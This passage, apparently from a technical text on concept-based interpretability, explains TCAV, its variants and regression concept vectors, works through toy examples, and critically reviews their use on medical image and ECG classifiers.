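The team also tested the classifier on ten ECG fragments from real patient histories, containing 59 normal beats and 17 premature ventricular contractions. Cohen's kappa between the network's classes and an expert's labels was 0.8905. This kappa concerns the network's accuracy, unlike the nearly identical one from the 2024 heartbeat experiment. Kovalchuk and colleagues illustrate the explanations with examples but give no score for them.

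The new method no longer addresses whether the network encodes the medical features. In Ukrainian-language slides on the project, Kovalchuk and Barmak (2025) state that the method uses medical features known in advance to interpret and confirm the classifier's results, rather than looking for the parts of the signal that were important to the classifier. Such an explanation describes the heartbeat rather than the network, and it would be the same for any other network that gave the beat the same label. It can still serve as a check on the network's result. If the network reports a premature ventricular contraction and the software finds a normal P wave and a narrow QRS complex, at least one of them is probably wrong, and a cardiologist should look at the trace.

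## Zebra stripes and retinal damage: testing whether a concept moves the prediction

A transition matrix relates a layer's activations to expert features but ignores what the rest of the network does with those activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an older method that takes this into account, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV uses example images of a concept to find a direction in activation space that represents it, then measures whether a small move in that direction would raise the network's output for a class. Other researchers later extended the idea to continuous measurements.

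### From example images to a score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images, and scale it to length one. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
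5. For each image x of the class under study, calculate the sensitivity score S(x), the rate at which the class's output rises as the activations move along v.
6. Report the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity score. This is the TCAV score.

The output in step 5 is the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. If h(a) is the logit as a function of the layer's activations, then

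S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but takes it with respect to single pixels. This method produces one number for each concept and image. The step 3 classifier's accuracy on new images indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, while the sensitivity scores provide evidence about whether the network uses it.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the zebra logit is h = 4a₁ − a₁a₂, which has the gradient (4 − a₂, −a₁). The striped photographs have average activations (5, 4) and the random ones (1, 1), and the classifier's boundary lies at right angles to the line between these averages. The difference is (4, 3), with length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). Four photographs of zebras then give:

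| Image | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6 |
| B | (2, 1) | (3, −2) | 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 |
| C | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| D | (3, 2) | (2, −3) | 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivity scores are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Image C counts as much as image A, although its logit rises thirteen times more slowly. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines a variant that averages the sensitivity scores, so their sizes count. This gives 0.95 here.

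A derivative describes an infinitely small step, and the network may respond differently to a large one. Adding the whole difference between striped and random photographs, (4, 3), would raise the logit of image A from 4 to 5 but lower the logits of the other three images. A positive sensitivity score is therefore evidence that the output depends on the direction v for small steps from the image, but it may not predict what would happen if someone edited more stripes into the photograph.

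### The test against random concepts

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs by repeating the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and using a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter to account for testing more than one hypothesis.

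With two random sets, v is as likely to point one way as the other, so the scores average 0.5. But a single run can score high by chance. If the chosen layer feeds the logit through a purely linear step, the gradient is the same for every image, so all the sensitivity scores have the same sign and each run gives exactly 0 or 1. A random direction then gets a perfect score of 1 half the time.

A concept can pass the test without being important. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then t = 0.02/(0.1/√500) ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant even though the average is only 0.02 above 0.5. The test also cannot detect a fault in the concept images, because every run uses the same ones. If all the striped photographs happen to show animals on grass, the CAV may point partly towards grass in all 500 runs.

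For closely related concepts, the analyst can replace the random images with images of the alternatives, such as dotted and meshed textures. This gives a relative CAV, which points from those textures towards stripes. Many of the original results use relative CAVs, so they show that stripes matter more than dots to the zebra class, but not how much stripes matter on their own.

### The original experiments

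Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two then widely used image classifiers. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. In one layer, "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but it failed the significance test, and "striped" always scored highest among the CAVs that passed. For dumbbells, "arms" was the most important of the tested concepts, even though each concept was represented by only 30 pictures from an image search. This agreed with an earlier visualisation that had produced a dumbbell with an arm attached.

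Other results exposed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and ping-pong balls were associated with one race, which confirmed an earlier qualitative finding. The networks had not learned to label any of these concepts. A saliency map could have highlighted the people in such photographs, but an analyst would have had to look through many maps to notice the pattern.

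The linear classifiers recognised colours accurately from activations throughout the network, but recognised people and objects better from later layers. This fits the usual picture, in which early layers respond to simple patterns and later layers combine them.

The medical experiment concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable form of retinal damage that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the back of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant sign.

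For grade 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as doctors would expect, but so did another type of lesion, abbreviated HMA, that is more common at grade 2. The network often graded eyes as 2 when the correct grade was 1. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA for grade 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV may help experts interpret and correct a model's errors.

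The high score does not establish that the model's response to HMA caused the errors. It means that moving along the HMA direction raises the grade 1 logit for most grade 1 images, which on its own makes a prediction of grade 1 more likely. The prediction would shift towards grade 2 only if the grade 2 logit rose faster, and the score doesn't measure that because it counts only how often the grade 1 logit rises. The HMA direction may also have overlapped with the one for microaneurysms. The experiment gave the doctor a specific and plausible suspicion about the model, but Kim and colleagues report no follow-up in which changing the model's response to HMA corrected the errors.

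### Why more images do not always help

Each new set of random images gives a slightly different CAV. In the zebra example, turning v by five degrees, to (0.85, 0.53), changes the sensitivity score of image D from −0.2 to 0.11, which raises the TCAV score from 0.75 to 1. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn that an analyst could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

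Using more random images is often only a partial remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variances of the CAV and of each sensitivity score fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because some images have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign.

The flip is most troublesome when the network encodes a feature without using it. Suppose the toy network's output is a₁, the concept is a₂, and the two are independent. With unlimited data, the CAV would be (0, 1) and every sensitivity score would be zero. With a finite sample, the CAV is about (δ, 1), where δ is a small random error, and every image's sensitivity score is δ. The TCAV score is then 1 if δ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A hundred times as many images would make δ about ten times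 smaller, but it would still be equally likely to be positive or negative.

For a single image, we can model the estimated sensitivity as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive sign is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ/σ = 0.05, this probability is 69% with 100 images and over 99% with 2,500, so weak effects do settle eventually. If μ = 0, it is 50% for any N.

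The experiments covered image classifiers, language models, models that combine images and text, and a small network that predicts income from census data. For each N between 10 and 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 CAVs and repeated the experiment ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed about constant in most. They therefore recommend dividing the random images among s separate runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. For uses that need an accurate direction instead of a score, such as steering a model's behaviour, they recommend a single large sample.

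### Replacing the sign count with a smooth function

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the instability to the sudden jump from 0 to 1 as a sensitivity score crosses zero. Their α-TCAV replaces the jump with a smooth curve. For m images of the class, the score is

TCAV_α = (1/m) · Σ Φ(α · S(xᵢ))

A strongly positive sensitivity contributes nearly 1, a strongly negative one nearly 0, and one near zero about 0.5. The parameter α sets the steepness, and the formula approaches ordinary TCAV as α grows. With α = 1, the four zebras contribute 0.995, 0.885, 0.579 and 0.421, an average of 0.72. The five-degree turn raises this average only to 0.78, while it raises the ordinary TCAV score from 0.75 to 1.

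The right steepness depends on how uncertain each sensitivity score is. Schnoor and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix C of the CAV and use it to calculate the standard deviation of each image's score:

τ(x) = √(∇hᵀ C ∇h)

Each image then gets the value Φ(κ · S(x)/τ(x)). With κ = 1, this is the probability that the sensitivity is truly positive, given no prior information about it. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), its average matches that of s separate runs, so there is no need to train s classifiers.

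They tested both settings on a network that identifies bird species, using ten attributes, ten species and up to 400 images per CAV. They recomputed each CAV 250 times. The setting matched to five runs gave almost the same average scores as the five runs, and had the lowest variance of the methods compared. The ranking of the attributes hardly changed. In theory, the variance is never higher than with separate runs, and is about a third lower when the concept is neutral.

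This contradicts the advice to split the images among several runs, but both groups can be right because they made different comparisons. Splitting improves on a single run that counts signs. If a smooth function replaces the sign count, a single CAV from all the images does at least as well as splitting, if the analyst can estimate C accurately.

The smooth score does not fully cure the problem of unused features. For one image with a true sensitivity of zero, the formulas give these variances:

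| Method | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| Sign from one run | 0.25 |
| Average sign from five runs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.032 |
| α-TCAV as a probability (κ = 1) | 0.083 |

None of them depends on N, because both settings of κ make the curve steeper as the CAV becomes more accurate. With κ = 1, the score for such an image is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so it is 0.95 or higher one time in twenty. The score settles at one half with more images only if the analyst holds α fixed.

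Smoothing does not remove confounders either. Some attributes are more common in certain bird species, so a CAV computed from photographs pooled across species may partly point towards those species. Schnoor and colleagues also computed directions by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The share of images with a positive sensitivity sometimes differed considerably between the pooled and within-species directions.

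### Directions from averages

Training hundreds of classifiers is slow, since a layer of a modern image network can have over a million activations. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the average activations of all the images, concept and random together, from the average of the concept images, and scales the result to length one. In the zebra example, with equally large sets, the overall average is (3, 2.5). Subtracting it from the concept average, (5, 4), gives (2, 1.5), which scales to the same v = (0.8, 0.6) as before. Across a range of image networks, FastCAV was 46 times faster on average, and up to 64 times faster, than training a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier for this purpose.

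A related method, PatternCAV, subtracts the average of the random images instead. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods always give the same direction. With n₁ random images and n₂ concept images, the FastCAV vector before scaling is n₁/(n₁ + n₂) times the PatternCAV vector. In a comparison on the census data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the direction given by the difference of averages had the lowest variance for any given amount of computing time.

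A stable direction can still be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV agrees with a support vector machine if the two sets of activations form equally large, round, normally distributed clouds and there are far more activations than images. Real activations are correlated, so the clouds are rarely round, and the directions from the two methods can then lead to opposite conclusions.

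In the toy network with correlated activations, for example, the difference of averages has a component along a₁, the activation that the output depends on. If the correlation is positive, every sensitivity score is therefore positive, while a good classifier's direction gives scores of zero. Because TCAV counts only the signs of the scores, even a correlation of 0.01 would give the unused concept a perfect score if the averages were accurate enough.

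In other cases the classifier's direction is misleading. Suppose that a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise, and that the output is −a₂. The classifier learns to subtract a₂ to cancel the noise, so its direction is proportional to (1, −1). Every sensitivity score along this direction is positive, yet changing c would not affect the output. The difference of averages is (1, 0), which correctly gives a sensitivity of zero. PatternCAV is meant to reduce this influence of unrelated patterns. If the two directions give different TCAV scores, at least one of them changes something other than the concept.

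### How the comparison images can change the answer

The choice of random images deserves as much attention as the choice of concept images. Suppose the random images in the zebra example had average activations of (5, 1) instead of (1, 1). Subtracting this average from that of the striped images gives (0, 3), so v = (0, 1), and the sensitivity scores of the four zebras are −1, −2, −1 and −3. The TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0, although the network, the zebras and the striped images are the same.

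An attacker could exploit this. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* described attacks on TCAV in 2021, and the 2025 paper by Schnoor and colleagues adds one that works directly on the activations. The attacker picks a sign to avoid for each of several classes, then optimises the CAV so that as few images as possible have that sign. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack shifted the sensitivity scores of three classes at once, in directions the experimenters chose.

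Schnoor and colleagues present this as a worst case. A real attacker would still have to find a reasonable-looking set of comparison images that produces the manipulated direction. But a company that wanted to show that its model ignores gender could choose from hundreds of plausible comparison sets and report the most favourable one. An outside auditor should therefore choose the images, or at least repeat the test with others.

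### Layers, entangled concepts and image position

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examine three further reasons why a CAV may not mean what its label suggests.

A CAV belongs to one layer, and CAVs for the same concept in different layers are generally not equivalent. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. If the later layer replaces negative activations with zero, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves it at zero. No single vector in the later layer can match both changes. TCAV scores from two layers may therefore disagree without either being wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

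A CAV may also encode more than one concept. If most of the striped examples are red, the vector may encode both stripes and redness, in which case the TCAV score for stripes includes the effect of redness. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second if images that show the second have larger dot products with the CAV than images that do not. The cosine of the angle between two CAVs should be near zero for unrelated concepts, so a value far from zero suggests entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues checked a published use of CAVs on a melanoma classifier and found that entanglement made the results uninterpretable.

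The third problem is that a CAV may depend on where the concept appears in the image. TCAV usually flattens an image network's activations into one vector, with separate entries for each place in the image. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". This could matter for lesions that tend to appear in one part of the retina. It can also be useful, because an analyst can build separate CAVs for stripes on the left and right and test whether the network treats them alike.

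To study these effects, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a collection of artificial images of simple shapes. The experimenter sets each shape's colour, brightness, size, texture and position, and decides which combinations define a class, so the true relation between concepts and classes is known. They conclude that a TCAV score on its own is easy to misread, but not that people should stop using CAVs.

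### Concepts without a straight boundary

All of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training does not require a network to arrange concepts this way, even if it separates the classes well. For example, four classes could lie at the corners of a square in activation space, with zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line could separate any one class from the other three, but not the striped animals from the plain ones. The striped and plain animals both average to (0, 0), so FastCAV would find no direction.

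Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure how close two activation vectors are with a kernel, a function such as exp(−‖a − b‖²) that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the other examples. At the zebra corner, this is

(1 + 0.0003)/2 − (0.018 + 0.018)/2 ≈ 0.48

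and it is equally high at the tiger corner, but about −0.48 at the other two. In practice, a support vector machine with such a kernel draws the boundary of the concept activation region. The TCAR score for a class is the share of its images whose activations lie inside.

In tests on handwritten digits, bird photographs and heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, the regions identified concepts more accurately than straight boundaries, especially in the last layers. Straight boundaries did better in the early layers than in the late ones because the early layers have many more activations, and almost any two small sets of points can be separated in a space with enough dimensions.

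Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared both kinds of score with the true share of each class's examples that show the concept, according to human labels. The correlations were:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They interpret the higher correlations as more faithful explanations, but the comparison favours TCAR by design. TCAR counts how many images contain the concept, so any accurate concept detector would do well, whether or not the network used the concept. It uses neither the gradient nor any layer after the chosen one. TCAV measures how the output responds to a change, which need not match the share of images with the concept. If every zebra photograph showed grass and the network ignored it, the correct TCAR score for grass would be 1, while the sensitivity would be zero. Concept activation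 regions therefore improve the test of whether the network encodes a feature, but lose the part of TCAV that helps test whether the network uses it.

The same limit applies to their medical example. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer in a dataset of 171,942 men, and could read an established five-level cancer grade from its activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. The network never received the grade as an input, but it did receive the two Gleason scores, the tissue ratings from which doctors calculate the grade, so the activations may have preserved that information. The classifier in this example also used a straight boundary, so the result is no evidence that regions were necessary.

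### Concept-based saliency maps

TCAV describes a whole class and does not show where in an image the concept appears. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine CAVs with saliency maps to show both what the network responded to and where. Their system finds its own concepts, so nobody has to collect examples by hand. It works in four stages:

1. A language model suggests visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model then looks for them in the images, and the system keeps those that appear often enough.
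2. For each concept, the system computes a CAV as the difference between the average activations of image segments with the concept and segments with other concepts.
3. It averages the CAV over all image positions, which leaves one weight per channel, a grid of activations that respond to the same pattern at different places. The weighted sum of the channels gives a map of where the concept appears. The system multiplies this map by a second one, which traces the class score back through the network.
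4. It blanks out the concept's region and measures the relative drop in the predicted probability. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the concept's map gets a weight of 0.33. The final picture is the weighted sum of all the concept maps.

The last stage goes beyond the small steps of TCAV because it changes the input and observes the output. It still has the usual difficulty with edited inputs. Blanking a region also removes everything else in it, so if the concept is a beak's colour, the beak's shape is lost too.

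Elisha and colleagues evaluate the maps by removing pixels from an image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the network's confidence falls. Lower scores are better. For one standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, ConEx scored 8.49, compared with 9.53 for the best competitor and 12.74 for Grad-CAM, a widely used kind of saliency map. Its lead over the best competitor is modest, and the test resembles the fourth stage of the method, which already weights concepts by how much confidence falls when they disappear. A benchmark of artificial birds with removable parts provides a more independent test, and ConEx had a correctness score of 0.64 on it, against 0.61 for the next best method.

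In one study, 58 participants saw an image with one highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier methods that also find concepts automatically. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, but not that the network relies on them. The maps currently work only for convolutional networks, which preserve positions in the image from layer to layer. For vision transformers, the other main type of image network, the system can compute CAVs and describe whole classes but cannot show where a concept appears.

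## Breast cancer images: relating network activity to measured cell and tissue properties

TCAV needs images that either show a concept or do not. This works for stripes, but pathologists judge the nuclei of breast cells by how large, irregular and unevenly stained they are, and a cut-off between "normal" and "large" would discard much of that information. *Deep Learning Interpretability*, a book chapter on clinical concepts in image networks, gives lesion size as another property that needs to be expressed as a number. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) keep TCAV's derivative but replace its classifier with a regression, so that the concept can be a measurement.

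### From a measurement to a direction

The analyst measures a property c(x) on a set of images, such as the average area of the nuclei, and records the activations a(x) of one layer. The analyst then uses least squares to find the weights v that bring v·a(x) closest to c(x). The vector v, scaled to length one, is the regression concept vector (RCV), the direction in activation space along which the measurement increases. The sensitivity score has the same form as in TCAV, S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v, except that f is the network's estimated probability of a tumour instead of a logit.

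The same regression underlies the transition matrix, T = A⁺B, whose column j is

tⱼ = A⁺bⱼ

where bⱼ lists the measurements of feature j. This is the least-squares solution for that feature alone, and dividing it by its length gives the RCV, vⱼ = tⱼ/‖tⱼ‖. (If the software adds a constant term to the regression, the two agree once the analyst has subtracted the averages from both tables.)

The derivative therefore distinguishes the two methods. In the earlier example with three heartbeats, T was (116.7, 76.7), which gives v = (0.84, 0.55). A network that outputs a₁ has a sensitivity of 0.84 to QRS width, one that outputs a₂ has a sensitivity of 0.55, and one that outputs 0.55a₁ − 0.84a₂ has a sensitivity of zero. All three have the same transition matrix. Barmak and colleagues could have computed the derivative for all their features with one backward pass per beat and no new measurements.

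This is some evidence that the network uses the feature as well as encoding it, but it is not conclusive, because a move along v may also change other features, and the output may respond to those. A complete transition matrix T partly solves this. The analyst can look for a step d with dT = (1, 0, …, 0), which raises the estimate of one feature by one unit and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The step may still change features that are not in the table, and these may affect the output.

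### The Br score

TCAV counts how many sensitivities are positive and ignores how well the direction represents the concept. Graziani and colleagues propose a different summary, bidirectional relevance:

Br = R² × μ/σ

R² is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities over the test images. They then divide each concept's score by the largest absolute score, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1.

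Suppose three images have sensitivities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to one concept, and 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2 to another, with R² = 0.5 for both. The unscaled scores are 0.5 × 0.03/0.01 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.33. The second concept has an average effect nearly seven times as large but a much lower Br. Multiplying all the sensitivities by a thousand would leave μ/σ unchanged, although Graziani and colleagues present Br as taking their size into account. Br increases as the sensitivities become more consistent relative to their mean, and if every image has the same sensitivity, however small, σ is zero and Br is infinite.

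The final scaling also guarantees that some concept scores 1 or −1, even if the network hardly responds to any of them. In the layer directly before a single sigmoid output, the score reduces to R² with a sign, because the sensitivity is f(1 − f) times a constant that depends on the concept, so μ/σ has the same absolute value for every concept. Reporting R² and the sensitivities separately is safer, since they measure different things.

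### Nuclei in lymph-node tissue

In the 2018 experiment, Graziani and colleagues trained a ResNet101, a standard image classifier with 101 layers, to tell tumour from normal tissue. They used more than 40,000 small patches of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. The network correctly classified 92.4% of patches from patients not in the training data. A leading classifier of the time, trained on 600,000 patches, reached 98.7%.

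The measurements came from 300 patches of breast tissue in a separate collection, in which annotators had outlined every nucleus. Graziani and colleagues took their cue from the Nottingham system for grading breast cancer, which considers how much nuclei vary in size and shape, and computed six averages per patch. Three describe form: area, eccentricity (how elongated the nucleus is) and the Euler number, which is the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes. The other three are texture statistics that compare the grey levels i and j of neighbouring pixels:

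- Contrast is the average of (i − j)².
- Texture correlation is the ordinary correlation between i and j.
- Angular second moment (ASM) is the sum of the squared frequencies of all grey-level pairs, which is high when a few combinations dominate.

A checkerboard with grey levels 1 and 3 has a contrast of 4 and a texture correlation of −1. Rearranging the same pixels into a dark half and a light half lowers contrast almost to 0 and raises correlation almost to 1, while ASM stays near 0.5.

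Graziani and colleagues calculated sensitivities on 300 lymph-node patches. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so rougher texture tended to push the prediction towards tumour. Texture correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it pushed the prediction strongly away from tumour. They see this as consistent with the Nottingham system, in which dark, heavily stained nuclei count as abnormal.

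The two texture results are not independent evidence. If σ² is the variance of the grey levels, then

contrast = 2σ² × (1 − texture correlation)

For a given variance, higher correlation always means lower contrast. The tumour may also be a confounder, since it changes many properties of a nucleus at once. A regression on tumour patches alone would have helped separate these effects, but the 300 measured patches had no tumour labels.

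The results for the Euler number show the advantage of including R². Its regression was unstable, with an average R² close to zero, so its vector was probably a random direction. But the t-test on TCAV scores gave p = 0.01, right at the chosen threshold, which Graziani and colleagues count as passing. With Br, the p-value was 1.0. The p-value for eccentricity was also higher with Br (0.30) than with TCAV scores (0.02). However, a low R² means only that the layer does not encode the measurement linearly, and the network might still use it in some other form.

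### Whether the fit held on new patches

The 2018 paper describes R² as computed for all the patches and mentions no held-out set. If the same patches were used to fit the regression, the R² would be worthless, because a flattened layer of this network has far more than 300 activations and the regression could reproduce any 300 measurements exactly, as happened with the heart scans.

The reported R² values remove most of the doubt, because exact fits would have given R² = 1 for every measurement, including the Euler number. In a follow-up paper, *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) state that R² measures performance on unseen data. However, they do not report how they divided the patches, and patches from one slide look alike. If patches from the same slide were used for both fitting and testing, R² would overstate how well the fit works for a new patient.

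The follow-up dropped eccentricity and the Euler number, and obtained these results for the other four:

| Measurement | R², flattened | R², max-pooled | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| ASM | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture correlation | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.01 | −1 |

Both R² columns are for the deepest layer tested. Max-pooling keeps only the highest activation of each channel, wherever in the image it occurs, which leaves far fewer numbers to fit. Ridge regression raised R² a little further, but the best fit still leaves 30% of the variation in ASM unexplained.

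The result for area is odd because enlarged nuclei are a classic sign of cancer. Only 34% of patches had a positive sensitivity, yet the average was positive, so a minority with large positive values must have outweighed the rest. This may be partly because f is a probability, so its derivative contains the factor f(1 − f). That factor is 0.25 for a patch with a 50% tumour probability but about 0.01 for one with a 99% probability, so borderline patches weigh about 25 times as much in the average.

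### Retinal vessels and handwritten digits

*Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2019) applied the method to a network that classifies premature infants' retinas as normal, pre-plus or plus, the grade that usually needs prompt treatment. The network's test accuracy was 81.5%. Graziani, Brown and colleagues chose six of 143 existing blood vessel measurements, which describe curvature, width and tortuosity (the length of a vessel divided by the straight-line distance between its ends). Median curvature had the highest relevance, with a Br of −1 for normal eyes and 1 for plus. Tortuosity mattered only for plus, although the test set had only 20 such eyes.

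The network received only black-and-white outlines of the vessels, so it is unsurprising that vessel shape mattered. The individual explanations are more informative. For one plus eye that the network had graded as pre-plus, the sensitivities indicated that more curved and tortuous vessels would have raised the probability of plus.

This study also fitted the regressions separately within each class, which the heartbeat experiment did not do. Width and curvature passed this check, but R² for tortuosity was about zero in normal eyes. When the 2020 paper pooled normal and plus eyes, R² for median tortuosity rose to around 0.7. Some of the increase may come from pooling the activations, and normal eyes may vary too little in tortuosity to fit. But R² would also be expected to rise if the layer mainly encoded the diagnosis.

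A test on handwritten zeros and ones shows the problem of related features. The RCVs for eccentricity and perimeter were 174 degrees apart, or nearly opposite, and their Br scores were 0.92 and −0.92. Ones are narrow with short outlines and zeros are round with long outlines, so both scores reflect the same difference between the digits. A TCAV score of 0 means that every sensitivity was negative, which is as strong a result as a score of 1. Graziani and colleagues, however, take the scores of 0 for perimeter and area to mean that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant.

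Some later work builds the measurements into training instead of using them to explain the network afterwards. In *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs Improves Generalization* (2020), Graziani, Otálora and colleagues trained networks to learn interpretable tumour features. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a training penalty on activations that point away from the space spanned by the concept vectors.

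### Radiomics as a ready-made vocabulary

Choosing six measurements requires expert judgement, and outlining nuclei by hand is slow. Radiologists can draw on a larger set of measurements from radiomics, which uses standard formulas to describe the shape, brightness and texture of a marked region in a scan. The review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes a study that computed RCVs for radiomic features on mammogram patches to find which features mattered for classifying calcifications and masses.

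*Rad4XCNN* (Prinzi, Militello and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler way to link network features to radiomic features in breast ultrasound. Software computes 474 radiomic features for each lesion, and the network features are the activations of a late layer in a trained network. For every pair of a radiomic feature rᵢ and a network feature dⱼ, the method calculates Spearman's correlation ρ, which compares rankings instead of raw values. A pair counts as linked if ρ ≥ M, for thresholds M from 0.30 to 0.45. This rule excludes strong negative correlations, although a ρ of −0.9 is as informative as 0.9. A bar chart shows how many network features are linked to each radiomic feature.

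The networks first trained on a public collection of ultrasound images and then on lesions from a hospital in Palermo. Prinzi and colleagues tested them on other Palermo lesions and on 115 lesions from a second hospital, in Cefalù. For comparison, they trained conventional classifiers on the radiomic features:

| Model | Accuracy, Palermo | Accuracy, Cefalù |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
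| DenseNet121 | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Vision transformer | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Best radiomic model | 58.3% | 61.1% |

Prinzi and colleagues conclude that network features predict better and that radiomic features should serve only to explain them. The Palermo comparison is weaker than it looks. They describe a test set of 47 lesions, but all the accuracies are multiples of 1/36. The cancer detection rates fit 15 malignant lesions for the networks and 13 for the radiomic models, so the two kinds of model were apparently tested on different lesions. They also chose ResNet50 as the best model because of its result in Cefalù, so the 73.0% is no longer a fully independent test result.

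The gap is not general either. In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) trained models on 338 lung cancer patients and scored each model by its worse result on two test groups, one from a different collection. Radiomics was competitive for predicting tumour volume, tumour stage and two-year survival, though it had an unfair advantage for volume because the label came from the same tumour outline as the radiomic features. In head and neck cancer, *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (2026) reports that network features matched or beat radiomics at predicting whether the disease would spread.

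### What the correlations in Rad4XCNN mean

All the links with ResNet50 involve just five radiomic features. Energy and total energy have the most links, with 15 network features at the threshold of 0.30 and two at 0.45. The other three measure non-uniformity of texture. Prinzi and colleagues assume that linked features describe the same phenomenon, but a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to only about a fifth of the variance in the rankings, so most of what such a network feature responds to remains unexplained.

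Some links that pass the 0.30 threshold may be due to chance. If the calculation used the 190 Palermo training lesions and ResNet50's usual 2,048 features, there were almost a million pairs, and about a dozen would pass by chance. Prinzi and colleagues report no test with shuffled lesions, which would have given the exact number.

The five features may also partly reflect lesion size rather than texture. Energy is the sum of the squared grey levels in the lesion, so it grows with the number of pixels. Total energy is energy multiplied by pixel size, so the two are equivalent if all the pixels are equally large. The non-uniformity measures, in their usual unnormalised form, also grow with the lesion. The network could probably detect lesion size from the black border that Prinzi and colleagues added around small lesions to bring every image to 128 by 128 pixels. Size is unlikely to be the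 whole explanation, because the software measures area directly and area is not among the five. Repeating the correlation among lesions of similar size would show how much of the link remains.

Prinzi and colleagues found no links for the vision transformer. They attribute this to architecture, since convolutional networks and radiomic formulas both operate on small neighbourhoods, while transformers relate all parts of an image to one another. Another possible explanation is that the transformer encodes each measurement across many network features, in which case an RCV could find it. For example, if a radiomic feature is the sum of 16 independent network features with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√16 = 0.25, below every threshold, yet a regression on all 16 would recover it exactly.

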